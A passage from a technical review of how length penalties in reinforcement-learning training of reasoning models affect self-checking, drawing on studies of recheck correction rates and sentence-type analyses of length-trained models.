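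Other rewards set different thresholds. Under Yi and colleagues' reward with α = 2, a right answer adds as much reward as 2,000 extra tokens remove. If a check takes the response further past the shortest right rollout, it therefore has to raise the chance of a right answer by 50 percentage points if it uses 1,000 tokens, or by 15 if it uses 300, and few checks can do that. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model that Yi and colleagues released, with a 32,768-token limit. Its accuracy averaged 68.3% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 73.1% for the original model. The lower accuracy is consistent with this calculation, although the test didn't isolate checks from other reasoning.

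The condition is a case of rational metareasoning, a principle Russell and Wefald set out in 1991. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the value of a computation is its expected benefit minus a penalty for the compute it uses, and that an agent should stop thinking when no available computation has a positive value. *OS-Pruner* (2026) applies similar reasoning to deciding when to end a trace, and interprets the penalty per token as the rise in confidence needed to justify one more token. Whether a recheck is worthwhile depends on its length and reliability as well as the model's confidence in its current answer. A short, reliable recheck may still help a model that is 90% sure, while a model that is 50% sure may gain nothing from a long one that rarely finds the error.

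### When every rollout is right

When every rollout in a group is right, the update depends only on length and favors shorter answers. But the answers may all be right because the checks worked. Suppose drafts are wrong 5% of the time and all 16 rollouts in a group check their drafts and fix any errors. Every final answer is right, so the correctness scores are the same as on a question the model never gets wrong. A rollout that skips the check will earn more than the rest in the 19 out of 20 cases where its draft is right, and will lose reward only when its draft is wrong.

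Training can discourage a long right answer even when some answers in its group are wrong. Arora and Zanette's formula always scores a right answer above a wrong one, but the update depends on whether a rollout scores above or below its group's average. In their groups of eight, with α = 0.4 and right answers spread as in the example, a 5,000-token right answer earns 0.683. If six of the eight are right, the average reward is about 0.60, so the update makes the long answer more likely. If seven are right, the average is about 0.70, so the update makes it less likely. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem in a group with 15 right answers out of 16, where right answers of above-average length may inevitably get negative advantages.

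A steeper length penalty can make training discourage a right answer even when half the group is wrong. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with six rollouts, three of them right. Without a length penalty, each right rollout has an advantage of 1. When the penalty cuts their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, the advantage of the longest falls to −0.17, so the update discourages it. The model fails this question half the time, and long answers to such questions are the most likely to have needed their checks.

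Hu and colleagues prevent this by recalculating the penalty's strength for each group. They use the largest coefficient that leaves no right rollout with a negative advantage:

coefficient = share of rollouts that are wrong ÷ (mean length term − lowest length term)

The length term is zero for wrong answers and negative for right answers that run past an estimated optimal length. If every rollout is right, the length penalty disappears. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this version averaged 61.9% accuracy with 5,169 tokens, while a version with a fixed coefficient averaged 57.5% with 3,644. The original model scored 60.7% with 9,980 tokens. Because the fixed version also shortened responses more, the 4.4-point gap between the two versions mixes the effects of the coefficient and response length.

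### Why a small penalty can push as hard as a large one

A developer worried about lost checks could simply choose a small α, but α cancels on all-right groups if the training divides advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. To see why, write each reward as 1 − αs, where s is the rollout's length score:

advantage = −α(s − mean of s) ÷ (α × standard deviation of s) = −(s − mean of s) ÷ standard deviation of s

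The cancellation raises the error rate at which checking starts to earn more than skipping. In a group of 16 where the other 15 rollouts are right and have the same spread of lengths as the example, a 4,000-token rollout that includes a perfect check has an advantage of about −0.50. Without the check, it takes 3,000 tokens and gets about +0.50 if it is right, or about −3.87 if it is wrong, since it is then the only wrong answer in the group. Skipping the check therefore earns more on average until the draft is wrong about 23% of the time, and this threshold is nearly the same for α = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Without the division, the threshold for a perfect check is 2.3% for α = 0.1 and 0.2% for α = 0.01.

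Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for their own penalty. They note that the penalty strength cancels only while the differences in reward are much larger than the tiny constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A developer would therefore have to reduce the penalty strength almost to zero before its effect weakened.

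The cancellation also requires every answer in the group to be correct. A single wrong answer makes the standard deviation much larger, so the length differences have little effect unless α is large. The penalty's strength therefore still matters over a whole training run. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at two strengths, the weaker penalty led to a 4.0% higher accuracy gain and a 4.4% smaller length reduction.

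Developers can avoid the problem in two simple ways. Arora and Zanette dropped the division. Chang and colleagues kept it but used a filter from the DAPO recipe, which updates the model only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The filter removes the groups in which only length is left to reward. It also removes the questions on which the model writes the most obviously unnecessary text, but the responses of Chang and colleagues' models still became shorter by more than half.

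### One penalty for the whole response

A length penalty applies to useful text as well as redundant text, because the advantage is assigned to the whole rollout. *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Scheduling* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace in which a model needs 3,283 tokens to derive the right answer and uses 492 more to confirm it. If the penalty gives this rollout a negative advantage, 87% of the tokens it discourages belong to the derivation. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same objection to GRPO and warns that a simple length penalty may suppress useful thinking.

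Over many groups, a step that appears in both short and long rollouts gets positive advantages from some and negative ones from others, and these should roughly cancel, while a step that appears mainly in long rollouts gets mostly negative ones. The model can therefore learn to avoid steps that go with length. Checks are an obvious candidate because adding one makes a trace longer.

Learning which checks are useful is much harder. Long and colleagues found that most rechecks confirm the answer rather than correct it. If the model can't predict which kind a recheck will be when it starts writing it, what it learns about checking will mostly reflect the rechecks that confirm. Some later methods try to separate the two kinds by penalizing only the text after the answer first appears.

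### The argument that accuracy survives

To prove that their reward preserves accuracy, Arora and Zanette treat the model as a table that lists a fixed set of possible responses to each question and the probability of each response. They assume that the model can represent any such table and that every set contains a correct response.

The best possible table gives wrong responses no probability, so its accuracy is 100%. Wrong responses earn nothing, and right ones earn at least 1 − α, which is more than zero, so moving any probability from a wrong response to the right ones would increase the expected reward.

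The proof is valid, but it concerns a model for which p is zero, so a check can't break even under any penalty above zero. The objective favors the shortest correct response, which for most mathematics questions is the answer without any reasoning. The proof would therefore justify removing all reasoning as readily as removing a redundant recheck. But reasoning models write long traces because they can't go straight to the right answer to every question.

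Arora and Zanette call their setup highly simplified. They defend the first assumption on the grounds that neural networks are expressive, and the second on the grounds that a model can learn the right solution with enough data. A large network might well memorize the answers to its training problems, but the proof doesn't extend to new questions.

*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) uses a different simplification and gets the opposite result. It treats accuracy as a function of length, Acc(L), and considers the reward Acc(L) − λL, where λ is the penalty per token. Reward is highest at the length where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. If accuracy is still rising there, the model stops before reaching its full accuracy. For example, with a penalty of three percentage points per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token check that raises accuracy from 90% to 92% lowers the reward. This simplification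 also leaves out that accuracy can fall when a trace runs too long, and that cutting text beyond that point doesn't reduce accuracy. But it allows reasoning to improve the answer, which the table of responses excludes.

### Hard questions

Defenders of length penalties can reply that checks matter most on hard questions, where p is large and checking still raises expected reward. The break-even condition supports this. With α = 0.2, the example's 1,000-token check, which repairs half the errors and spoils 4% of right answers, raises expected reward once p exceeds 15.3%. Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model, trained without a length penalty, got 6% of GSM8K problems and 46% of AIME problems wrong. These are error rates for final answers, but its drafts are probably also wrong more often on AIME. The check would lose reward on most GSM8K problems and earn it on most AIME problems.

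Arora and Zanette's detailed results for that model follow the same pattern:

| Problem set | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary school) | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 82.3%, 106 tokens |
| MATH500 | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

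The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 11 points on the easiest set and 2 on the hardest. With 30 AIME questions and ten attempts at each, a 2-point difference could easily be chance. So the reply holds up for hard questions in this experiment, but accuracy fell on the easy ones, where users have most reason to expect a right answer. These totals don't show how much of the text the penalty removed was checking.

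The reply also holds only if the model can recognize a hard question while answering it. Training adjusts one set of weights for all questions, so a habit of submitting unchecked drafts can carry over from questions where it earns more reward to questions where checking would. Even when p is large, checking doesn't earn more reward if the model can't find its mistakes. At the AIME error rate of 46%, with α = 0.4 and 4% of right answers spoiled, a 1,000-token check in the example has to repair at least 18% of wrong drafts to break even.

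## How often does a model's self-check catch an error?

In the mathematics traces that researchers have labeled, about one recheck in ten finds a mistake and corrects it. The break-even condition depends instead on the share of errors that checks catch, which can be very different. Suppose a model rechecks 100 intermediate results and corrects 10 of them. It caught every error if only those 10 were wrong, but just one in five if 50 were wrong.

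### How GPT-5 labeled the rechecks

The one-in-ten figure comes from GPT-5 labels that Long and colleagues collected. GPT-5 first marked a line of the trace as reflective only if it explicitly commented on the model's own reasoning, such as "I should check". Recomputing a sum without comment did not count. GPT-5 then used the surrounding text to label each reflective line as a successful correction, an unsuccessful correction, an exploration of strategy, or unclear.

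For Qwen3-8B, 85 to 95% of rechecks were confirmatory, depending on the problem set, and the other three models also had far more confirmatory rechecks than corrective ones. A human expert labeled 1,000 reflective steps by the same rules and found 428 confirmatory rechecks and 54 corrective ones, so about 11% of the rechecks were corrective. GPT-5's labels matched the expert's on 88.7% of the steps and marked only one of the 54 corrective rechecks as confirmatory, so the low rate is probably not a labeling mistake.

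A bigger problem is that, under the rules, a recheck counts as successful only if it replaces a wrong result with a right one. The "unsuccessful" label covers everything else, including rechecks that overlook a real error, test the wrong thing or introduce a new mistake. So the 85 to 95% combines rechecks that had no error to find with rechecks that missed one. A model that misses errors may need better checks, but the percentage doesn't show how often rechecks miss them.

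The rate also depends on what counts as a correction. Long and colleagues built a second collection of about 10,000 rechecks, from problems in older AIME contests and the AMC, a related American competition. This time they used GPT-5 to label each recheck based on the surrounding text, excluding unclear cases. A recheck was labeled necessary if it led to any correction or change of plan, and about 30% of the collection met that definition. Depending on the definition and the problems, between about 5% and 30% of rechecks change something.

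### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied only what models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 rollouts on five sets of mathematics problems from each of eight open models, which had 7 to 685 billion parameters. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, marked every line that stated an answer to the question, and a program compared each answer with the key. The paper calls the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answers before and after it are both right or are the same wrong answer, and corrective if the answer changes from wrong to right.

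Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the reflections confirmed an earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected one. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points between the first answer and the final one. They conclude that the first try largely determines the result.

The same data look different when expressed as a share of errors. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy and the average number of tokens it wrote after its first answer. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The share of errors removed is a net figure, because some right answers also became wrong.

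| Problem set | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens after first answer | First-answer errors removed | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 2,345 | 67% | 45,000 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 3,326 | 28% | 44,000 |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 3,472 | 14% | 289,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 3,705 | 9% | 128,000 |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 3,676 | 2% | 919,000 |
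| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3,305 | 19% | 94,000 |

On MATH500, the text that Kang and colleagues found almost entirely confirmatory removed two thirds of the model's errors. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, also cut its error rate by two thirds, from 4.8% to 1.6%, and the other six models cut theirs by between 29 and 50%. On AIME 2024, no model removed more than 9% of its errors, and one ended with slightly more errors than it started with.

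This weakens the argument that checks are worth the compute on hard questions. Errors are more common on AIME, but the models repaired a much smaller share of them. A model that lacks the key idea for a problem will probably still lack it when it checks its work, whereas it can recognize a slip in an easy problem.

Part of the gap may come from the measurement. AIME answers are whole numbers, but many MATH500 answers are expressions, and a program that fails to match the first version of an expression would count a later restatement as a correction. A human review of 426 extracted answers found that about 6% were extracted wrongly, which is a large error rate when only 7.8% of first answers are wrong.

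Kang and colleagues also tested this more directly by using a small detector to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first answer. On average, this saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so by this measure the text after the first answer removed a little over half of the errors. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, about ten times the loss that the table implies. The detector may have mistaken some intermediate results for answers and stopped those attempts too soon.

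Confirmatory reflections may also have a use in training. Kang and colleagues took correct traces that stated the right answer more than six times and made six versions of each, ending after the first through sixth statements of the answer. They trained two conventional models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate these traces, keeping the total number of training tokens equal across versions. With Qwen3-8B's traces, models trained on the longest version scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for only 0.3. They suggest that the repeated solutions exposed the models to more ways of solving each problem.

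They had less success in teaching models to correct their errors. When they varied the share of training traces that contained a corrective reflection from 0 to 100%, the trained models' chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4 and 6%. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve correction in two other models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

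### Right answers that later turn wrong

A model can also reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace after every line and added a sentence saying that the model had found the answer, which forced it to give one. This showed whether the model would have been right if it had stopped there. If so, they call the text after that point "verbose overthinking" when the final answer is still right and "harmful overthinking" when it is wrong.

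Most of their experiments used models that reason about images, but they also tested two language models on text. Qwen3 finished with the right answer on 58.3% of AIME 2025 problems, but it would have been right at some line of its reasoning on 91.7%. So on a third of the problems, it had a right answer partway through and finished with a wrong one. The same happened on 22.1% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

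Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose after its first answer, which seems to contradict this, but they counted only answers that the model wrote on its own. Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every line, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 372 lines, so the model had hundreds of chances to give the right answer at least once. A model that has not settled between two values will sometimes give the right one when forced to answer, well before its reasoning supports that choice. Nobody could use the 91.7% in practice either, because picking the right moment to stop requires knowing the correct answer.

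Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain the early correct answers. If it did, models should lose right answers more often on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. Across their image benchmarks, the models lost a right answer in 11% of the multiple-choice cases and 24% of the free-form ones. This is good evidence against blind guessing, but it doesn't show that the model had settled on the right answer before losing it.

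Caldarella and colleagues had another model classify 4,842 traces in which an image-reasoning model lost a right answer. Most of the losses came from faulty logic or from misreading the image. Calculation errors weren't the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. The classification doesn't separate self-checks from other reasoning, so these figures can't be used as the spoiling rate in the break-even condition. But they suggest that a model is less likely to lose a right answer by recomputing a sum than by reinterpreting the problem.

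Models are also poor at recognizing a correct answer. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted the correct solution into a model's trace. The models often generated many more tokens, including doubts about the solution, and sometimes discarded it. On one especially hard problem, no model confidently reached the correct answer even after receiving it.

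Caldarella and colleagues tried ending a trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines in a row. This cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions on which the model had a right answer and lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. In some traces, the model evidently loses the right answer and then finds it again, and stopping early can prevent that recovery.

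### The value of a check before its result is known

Several measures of overthinking count a check as redundant based on its outcome. *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify traces that repeatedly verify information that is already correct. The classifying model put nearly 60% of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's traces on MATH500 in this group. But the reasoning model had no confirmation that the information was correct when it began to verify it.

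The same difficulty affects token counts. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds the earliest step at which a model, if asked, would already give its final answer. Across five models, 41 to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step, and the paper classifies them all as redundant. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* marks the first point at which a trace contains a correct answer, but doesn't assume that everything after that point is redundant.

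A check's value when the model begins it depends on the chance that it will find something. Ignoring the risk of spoiling a right answer, a check is worth making if

cost of a wrong answer > cost of the check ÷ chance that the check prevents a wrong answer

Suppose each recheck uses 150 tokens and one in ten corrects an error. Each correction then uses 1,500 tokens, including the nine rechecks that found nothing. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, that costs 7.5 cents. If only one correction in ten changes the final answer, preventing one wrong answer uses 15,000 tokens and costs 75 cents. That is expensive for a practice problem with a published solution, but very cheap for a drug dose or a figure in a company's accounts. In both cases 90% of the rechecks find no error, so you can't tell from that percentage whether the checking was wasteful.

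When a check finds no error, the draft is less likely to be wrong, so the next check is less likely to find anything. Suppose a draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 60% of errors and never raises a false alarm. The first check has a 6% chance of finding an error. If it finds none, the chance that the draft is wrong falls to about 4%. A second check of the same quality then has a 2.6% chance of finding an error, and a third has about a 1% chance. In practice, later checks are likely to do worse than this, because a model that reuses the same method tends to make the same mistake again.

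Both sides can therefore be partly right. The first check of a result may be well worth its tokens even if the fifth is not, and averaging over all the checks would obscure that difference. In Kang and colleagues' study, the model Magistral-Small stated an answer 9.3 times per response on MATH500.

Their data give some support for diminishing returns. In one version of the early-stopping test, they trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether reflection was likely to lead to a correction. Qwen3-8B could continue to its third answer on questions where the classifier predicted a correction, and had to stop at its first on the rest. Compared with always stopping at the first answer, this used 681 more tokens per MATH500 problem and raised accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 43,000 tokens for each extra right answer. Letting the model finish every response used another 2,162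 tokens per problem and added 1.4 points, or about 154,000 tokens for each extra right answer. These gains amount to only eight and seven problems out of 500, so the ratio between the two token figures is very uncertain.

The chance of finding an error also depends on whether the model has already made one. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how often reasoning models and conventional models recover after a detected failure in their reasoning. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often. On the visual reasoning problems in VisualPuzzles, the reasoning models recovered 23.0% of the time. On the logic questions in LogiQA2, the conventional models recovered more often. When LogiQA2 traces contained no detected failure, both kinds of model were right 96 to 99% of the time, which left few errors for a check to find.

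### Predicting which rechecks will matter

Long and colleagues tried to estimate how useful a recheck would be before the model carried it out. When the model begins a recheck, the selective version of their suppression system compares the text just before it with the collection of 10,000 past rechecks and finds the 30 with the most similar context, matching on words and symbols. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model should proceed. Otherwise, the model continues with the recheck.

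The wording of the inserted sentence mattered. A weaker version, saying there was no need to check, sometimes led the model to start another recheck, and the remark and the recheck could repeat in a loop. Even the stronger sentence sometimes failed, so the system waits three steps before it intervenes again.

The results below are averages over 2,294 rollouts per model, on five sets of mathematics problems.

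| Model | Accuracy, all rechecks allowed | Accuracy, selected rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, all detected rechecks suppressed | Tokens saved by selecting | Tokens saved by suppressing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 81.43% | 79.56% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 65.78% | 64.21% | 7.75% | 11.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 83.48% | 81.21% | 8.9% | 12.7% |

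Suppressing every detected recheck by Qwen3-8B on MATH500 gave the largest saving, 20.3%, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Long and colleagues nevertheless summarize the saving as up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained. The selective system saved at most 16.8%, on the same model and problems, and raised accuracy by 1.4 points.

Comparing the two kinds of suppression shows roughly how many tokens the rechecks allowed by the selective system used for each extra right answer. For Qwen3-8B, these rechecks used 315 tokens per response and came with 1.87 points of accuracy, which works out to about 17,000 tokens per extra right answer. The figure is also about 17,000 for each of the other two models. That many tokens would cost 85 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price.

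Chance could explain each of these accuracy gaps, and it's partly luck that the three models used such similar numbers of tokens per point of accuracy gained. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, QwQ-32B gained 4.2 points under selective suppression, and on AIME 2025 it lost 2.9. Still, allowing the selected rechecks raised average accuracy for all three models. The suppressed rechecks used about two to three times as many tokens as the allowed ones, and removing them changed average accuracy by less than a point in either direction.

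The evidence supports a narrower case against self-checks. Many rechecks in these traces could be predicted to be unnecessary just by searching for similar text. The rest were considerably more useful, though many would also have found nothing. A rule that removed every type of check with a 90% confirmation rate would remove both groups.

### From a corrected step to a corrected answer

A corrective recheck fixes an intermediate result, though the final answer may have been right without it. In the sample that the human expert labeled, 5.4% of reflective steps were corrective. If about a third of all steps are reflective, a trace contains roughly one correction every 55 lines, or six or seven in a 372-line AIME trace. But when Long and colleagues suppressed every detected recheck on AIME 2025, accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 4.4 points, depending on the model.

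The comparison is rough, because the line count comes from Caldarella and colleagues and the suppression didn't always work, but the gap is still large. Some corrections probably fixed slips in lines of reasoning that the model later abandoned. In other cases, the model might have noticed the slip anyway a few lines later, when a result didn't fit. The number of corrections therefore overstates how many final answers depend on them. Similarly, some checks that only confirmed a result were still useful.

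All these rates come from problems whose answers can be checked automatically, mostly in mathematics. Mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, so a mistake along the way doesn't lower the score if that answer is right. Other work has no single final answer to score. Caldarella and colleagues point out that a program can be partly correct, or can improve through later debugging, so there is no single point at which the model first reached the answer. In a long report or a piece of software, the intermediate results are part of what the user receives, so correcting one is useful even if the conclusion stays the same.

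## Which steps disappear when a model is trained to be brief?

A token count shows how much less a model writes, but not which steps it cuts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labeled every sentence in the responses of 15 language models by its role in solving the problem. They then did the same for three models that other researchers had trained to be brief. All three wrote less of everything, and their checking shrank by a larger proportion than their responses as a whole. The evidence is narrow because the comparison covers only mathematics problems and small models, with about 1.5 billion parameters.

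### Eight kinds of sentence

The labels come from Alan Schoenfeld's 1985 work on how people solve mathematics problems, which drew on hundreds of hours of recordings of people thinking aloud. His scheme had six types of activity and later gained a seventh, Monitor. Li and colleagues added an eighth, Answer, and named their labeling system ThinkARM. The invented examples below use the earlier problem about multiples of 3 and 5.

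| Type | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restates the problem | We need the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5. |
| Analyze | Draws an inference or recalls a principle | Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 15. |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | Next, count the multiples of 3. |
| Implement | Carries out a step, usually a calculation | 3 × 33 = 99, so there are 33. |
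| Explore | Tries out an idea without committing to it | Maybe the pattern repeats every 15 numbers. |
| Verify | Judges a result or a method | Let me double-check the 33. |
| Monitor | Marks a pause or hesitation | Hmm, wait. |
| Answer | States an answer to the whole problem | So the answer is 53. |

ThinkARM's Verify label does not exactly match self-checking. It includes judgments about whether a method is simple or effective, which may have nothing to do with errors. It can also miss part of a check, because each sentence gets only one label and a recalculation may be labeled Implement. Checks get the same label whether they correct an error or confirm a result, so ThinkARM measures how much a model checks but not how often it finds a mistake.

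The 15 models each answered 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH, producing 410,991 sentences in total. Li and colleagues labeled the responses to nine of the problems by hand and tested four language models against those labels. They report 7,067 sentences in this hand-labeled set, but their breakdown of the results adds up to 7,799. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 86.3% of sentences and GPT-4.1 on 86.1%, so they chose GPT-5 to label the full set of responses.

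That choice makes a bigger difference for checking than for the overall scores. GPT-5 recognized 87% of the sentences that people had labeled Verify, while GPT-4.1 recognized 68%. But about a fifth of the sentences GPT-5 labeled Verify had a different human label, most often Implement or Analyze.

### What three length-trained models stopped writing

Li and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with three models trained to control or shorten their responses. L1 was trained to match a length given in the prompt, ThinkPrune was trained under a token limit that was gradually lowered, and Arora and Zanette's model was trained with a reward that favors shorter correct answers. The table gives the average number of tokens per response and the change from the original model.

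| Type | Original model | L1 | ThinkPrune | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 414 | 227 (−45%) | 263 (−36%) | 272 (−34%) |
| Analyze | 2,666 | 447 (−83%) | 841 (−68%) | 1,505 (−44%) |
| Plan | 416 | 147 (−65%) | 209 (−50%) | 249 (−40%) |
| Implement | 3,404 | 829 (−76%) | 1,597 (−53%) | 1,960 (−42%) |
| Explore | 1,309 | 369 (−72%) | 436 (−67%) | 465 (−64%) |
| Verify | 1,131 | 170 (−85%) | 339 (−70%) | 528 (−53%) |
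| Monitor | 182 | 40 (−78%) | 73 (−60%) | 87 (−52%) |
| Answer | 376 | 208 (−45%) | 297 (−21%) | 246 (−35%) |
| All tokens | 9,897 | 2,437 (−75%) | 4,054 (−59%) | 5,312 (−46%) |

Sentences in the whole collection averaged about 20 tokens. At that length, the original model wrote about 56 sentences of verification per problem, compared with 26 for Arora and Zanette's model, 17 for ThinkPrune and 8 for L1. L1 still wrote more verification than the five conventional models in the study, which wrote between 24 and 91 tokens per problem, or about one to five sentences.

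Most of the lost verification would have disappeared even if the models had shortened everything equally. L1 would then have written about 278 Verify tokens, ThinkPrune 463 and Arora and Zanette's model 607. They wrote 39%, 27% and 13% fewer, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods selectively suppress evaluation rather than shortening responses uniformly. The numbers support a selective effect, but it is smaller than the total drops in Verify tokens of 85%, 70% and 53%. Verification made up only 13 to 14% of the tokens each model cut, while Analyze and Implement together made up more than half.

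Some of the shift in proportions is also unavoidable. Even a short response has to state an answer, and restating the question takes about as many words in a short solution as in a long one, so Read and Answer take up a larger share of a short response. Verify's share still falls when those two types are excluded, from 12.4% of the remaining tokens to 8.5% in L1, 9.7% in ThinkPrune and 11.0% in Arora and Zanette's model.

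Checking shrank faster than average, but so did other types of sentence. L1 lost almost as much of its analysis as of its verification. Analysis sentences work out how the quantities in a problem relate, so losing them could mean that the model repeats itself less or that it jumps sooner to a formula that may not apply. In Arora and Zanette's model, exploration fell more than verification did.

Li and colleagues attribute the different patterns to the training methods, and they describe Arora and Zanette's model as the closest to the original. But Arora and Zanette's method also shortened responses the least. Across the three models, shorter responses contained a smaller share of verification, so the differences could come from how much each method shortened responses. A fair comparison would need responses of equal length. L1's length depends on the target in the prompt, so a longer target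 might have restored some of its checks.

The share of exploration is better evidence that the methods themselves differ, because it doesn't follow output length. It rose from 13% to 15% in L1, which had the shortest outputs of the three models, and fell to 9% in Arora and Zanette's model, which had the longest.

The starting models also differed. Aggarwal and Welleck built L1 from DeepScaleR, a version of the original model that had been trained further and already wrote much shorter responses. Some of the text missing from L1's responses had therefore probably disappeared before its length training began.

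### Checks in the middle of the reasoning

Token counts don't show where in a trace a check occurs or what the model does after it. Li and colleagues therefore reduced each trace to its sequence of labels and looked for short patterns that the original model used and the length-trained models had lost. Analyze, Verify, Analyze was the pattern that best separated the original from both L1 and ThinkPrune.

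In the counting problem, a model might infer that numbers divisible by both 3 and 5 are multiples of 15, test this on 30 and 45, and then infer that it must add the multiples of 15 back once. The second inference relies on the first, so if the model drops the check, an error in the first carries into the second.

This finding is based on mutual information, which is higher when the presence or absence of a pattern in a trace better indicates which model wrote it. The pattern Analyze, Verify, Analyze scored 0.38 for L1 and 0.15 for ThinkPrune. For Arora and Zanette's model, the highest-scoring lost pattern was Monitor followed by Explore, at 0.10. Verify appeared in eight of the ten most distinctive patterns lost from L1, all ten for ThinkPrune, and three for Arora and Zanette's model.

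These scores partly reflect length, because they depend on whether a pattern appears in a trace at all. Suppose a model goes through this loop at random points, on average once every 2,000 tokens. About 99% of its 9,897-token traces would contain at least one loop, but only about 70% of its 2,437-token traces would, even though it checks at the same rate. The three models' top scores also follow the order of their trace lengths. Verify's prominence in the L1 and ThinkPrune lists is more informative than the size of the scores, because all the patterns in a list come from the same pair of models.

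### Why the end of a trace is exposed

Li and colleagues divided traces from ordinary reasoning models into 25 equal parts to find out when each type of sentence appears. Analysis and planning were most common early on, and calculation peaked in the middle. Verification occurred throughout but rose steadily towards the end.

A token cap puts checks at particular risk because a model can meet it by stopping soon after it reaches an answer. Kang and colleagues found that the text after the first answer mostly confirms that answer, so stopping early would remove many checks that don't change the answer, along with a few that matter.

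The lost loops suggest that the models also saved tokens earlier in the trace. A check between two inferences usually comes before the model has an answer, when an error can still affect later reasoning. Kang and colleagues' figures don't cover those checks, so they can't show how many were redundant.

How much checking there is to remove also depends on the model and the problem. On 50 primary-school problems from GSM8K, Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode used 56% of its tokens for verification, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. DeepSeek-R1 used 8% on GSM8K and 10% on the olympiad problems. Arora and Zanette found that a length penalty can remove more than three quarters of the tokens on GSM8K. A cut that large would have to remove a lot of checking from a model like Qwen3-32B, but would have to come mostly from other text in a model like DeepSeek-R1. Li and colleagues did not include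 length-trained models in their GSM8K test.

### Which checks go with right answers

Li and colleagues also examined whether a trace's structure predicts a correct answer. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a right answer change with each feature, to 500 traces from five open reasoning models. The features were the share of each sentence type, the number of times each type followed each other type, and three measures of overall length. They fitted the regression with Lasso, which sets the weakest coefficients to zero.

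The table gives the main coefficients involving Verify. The last column, calculated from them, gives the factor by which the odds of a right answer are multiplied when the feature is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Verify straight after Read | +0.27 | × 1.31 |
| Verify straight after Answer | +0.22 | × 1.25 |
| Share of tokens in Verify | +0.21 | × 1.23 |
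| Verify straight after Plan | +0.12 | × 1.13 |
| Verify straight after Analyze | +0.07 | × 1.07 |
| Analyze straight after Verify | −0.01 | × 0.99 |
| Plan straight after Verify | −0.25 | × 0.78 |
| Read straight after Verify | −0.25 | × 0.78 |
| Verify straight after Explore | −0.45 | × 0.64 |

Correct answers were associated with more verification overall and with checks made after the model stated an answer, while wrong answers were associated with checks made right after exploring. Li and colleagues interpret these checks as premature, because the model has not yet turned its ideas into a coherent hypothesis.

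The loss of Analyze, Verify, Analyze loops most distinguished L1 and ThinkPrune from the original model. But in the regression, the coefficients for Analyze and Verify steps were close to zero, so traces with more of these steps were barely more likely to be right. This is weak evidence that the loops are expendable, because the regression used larger models, none of which had length training.

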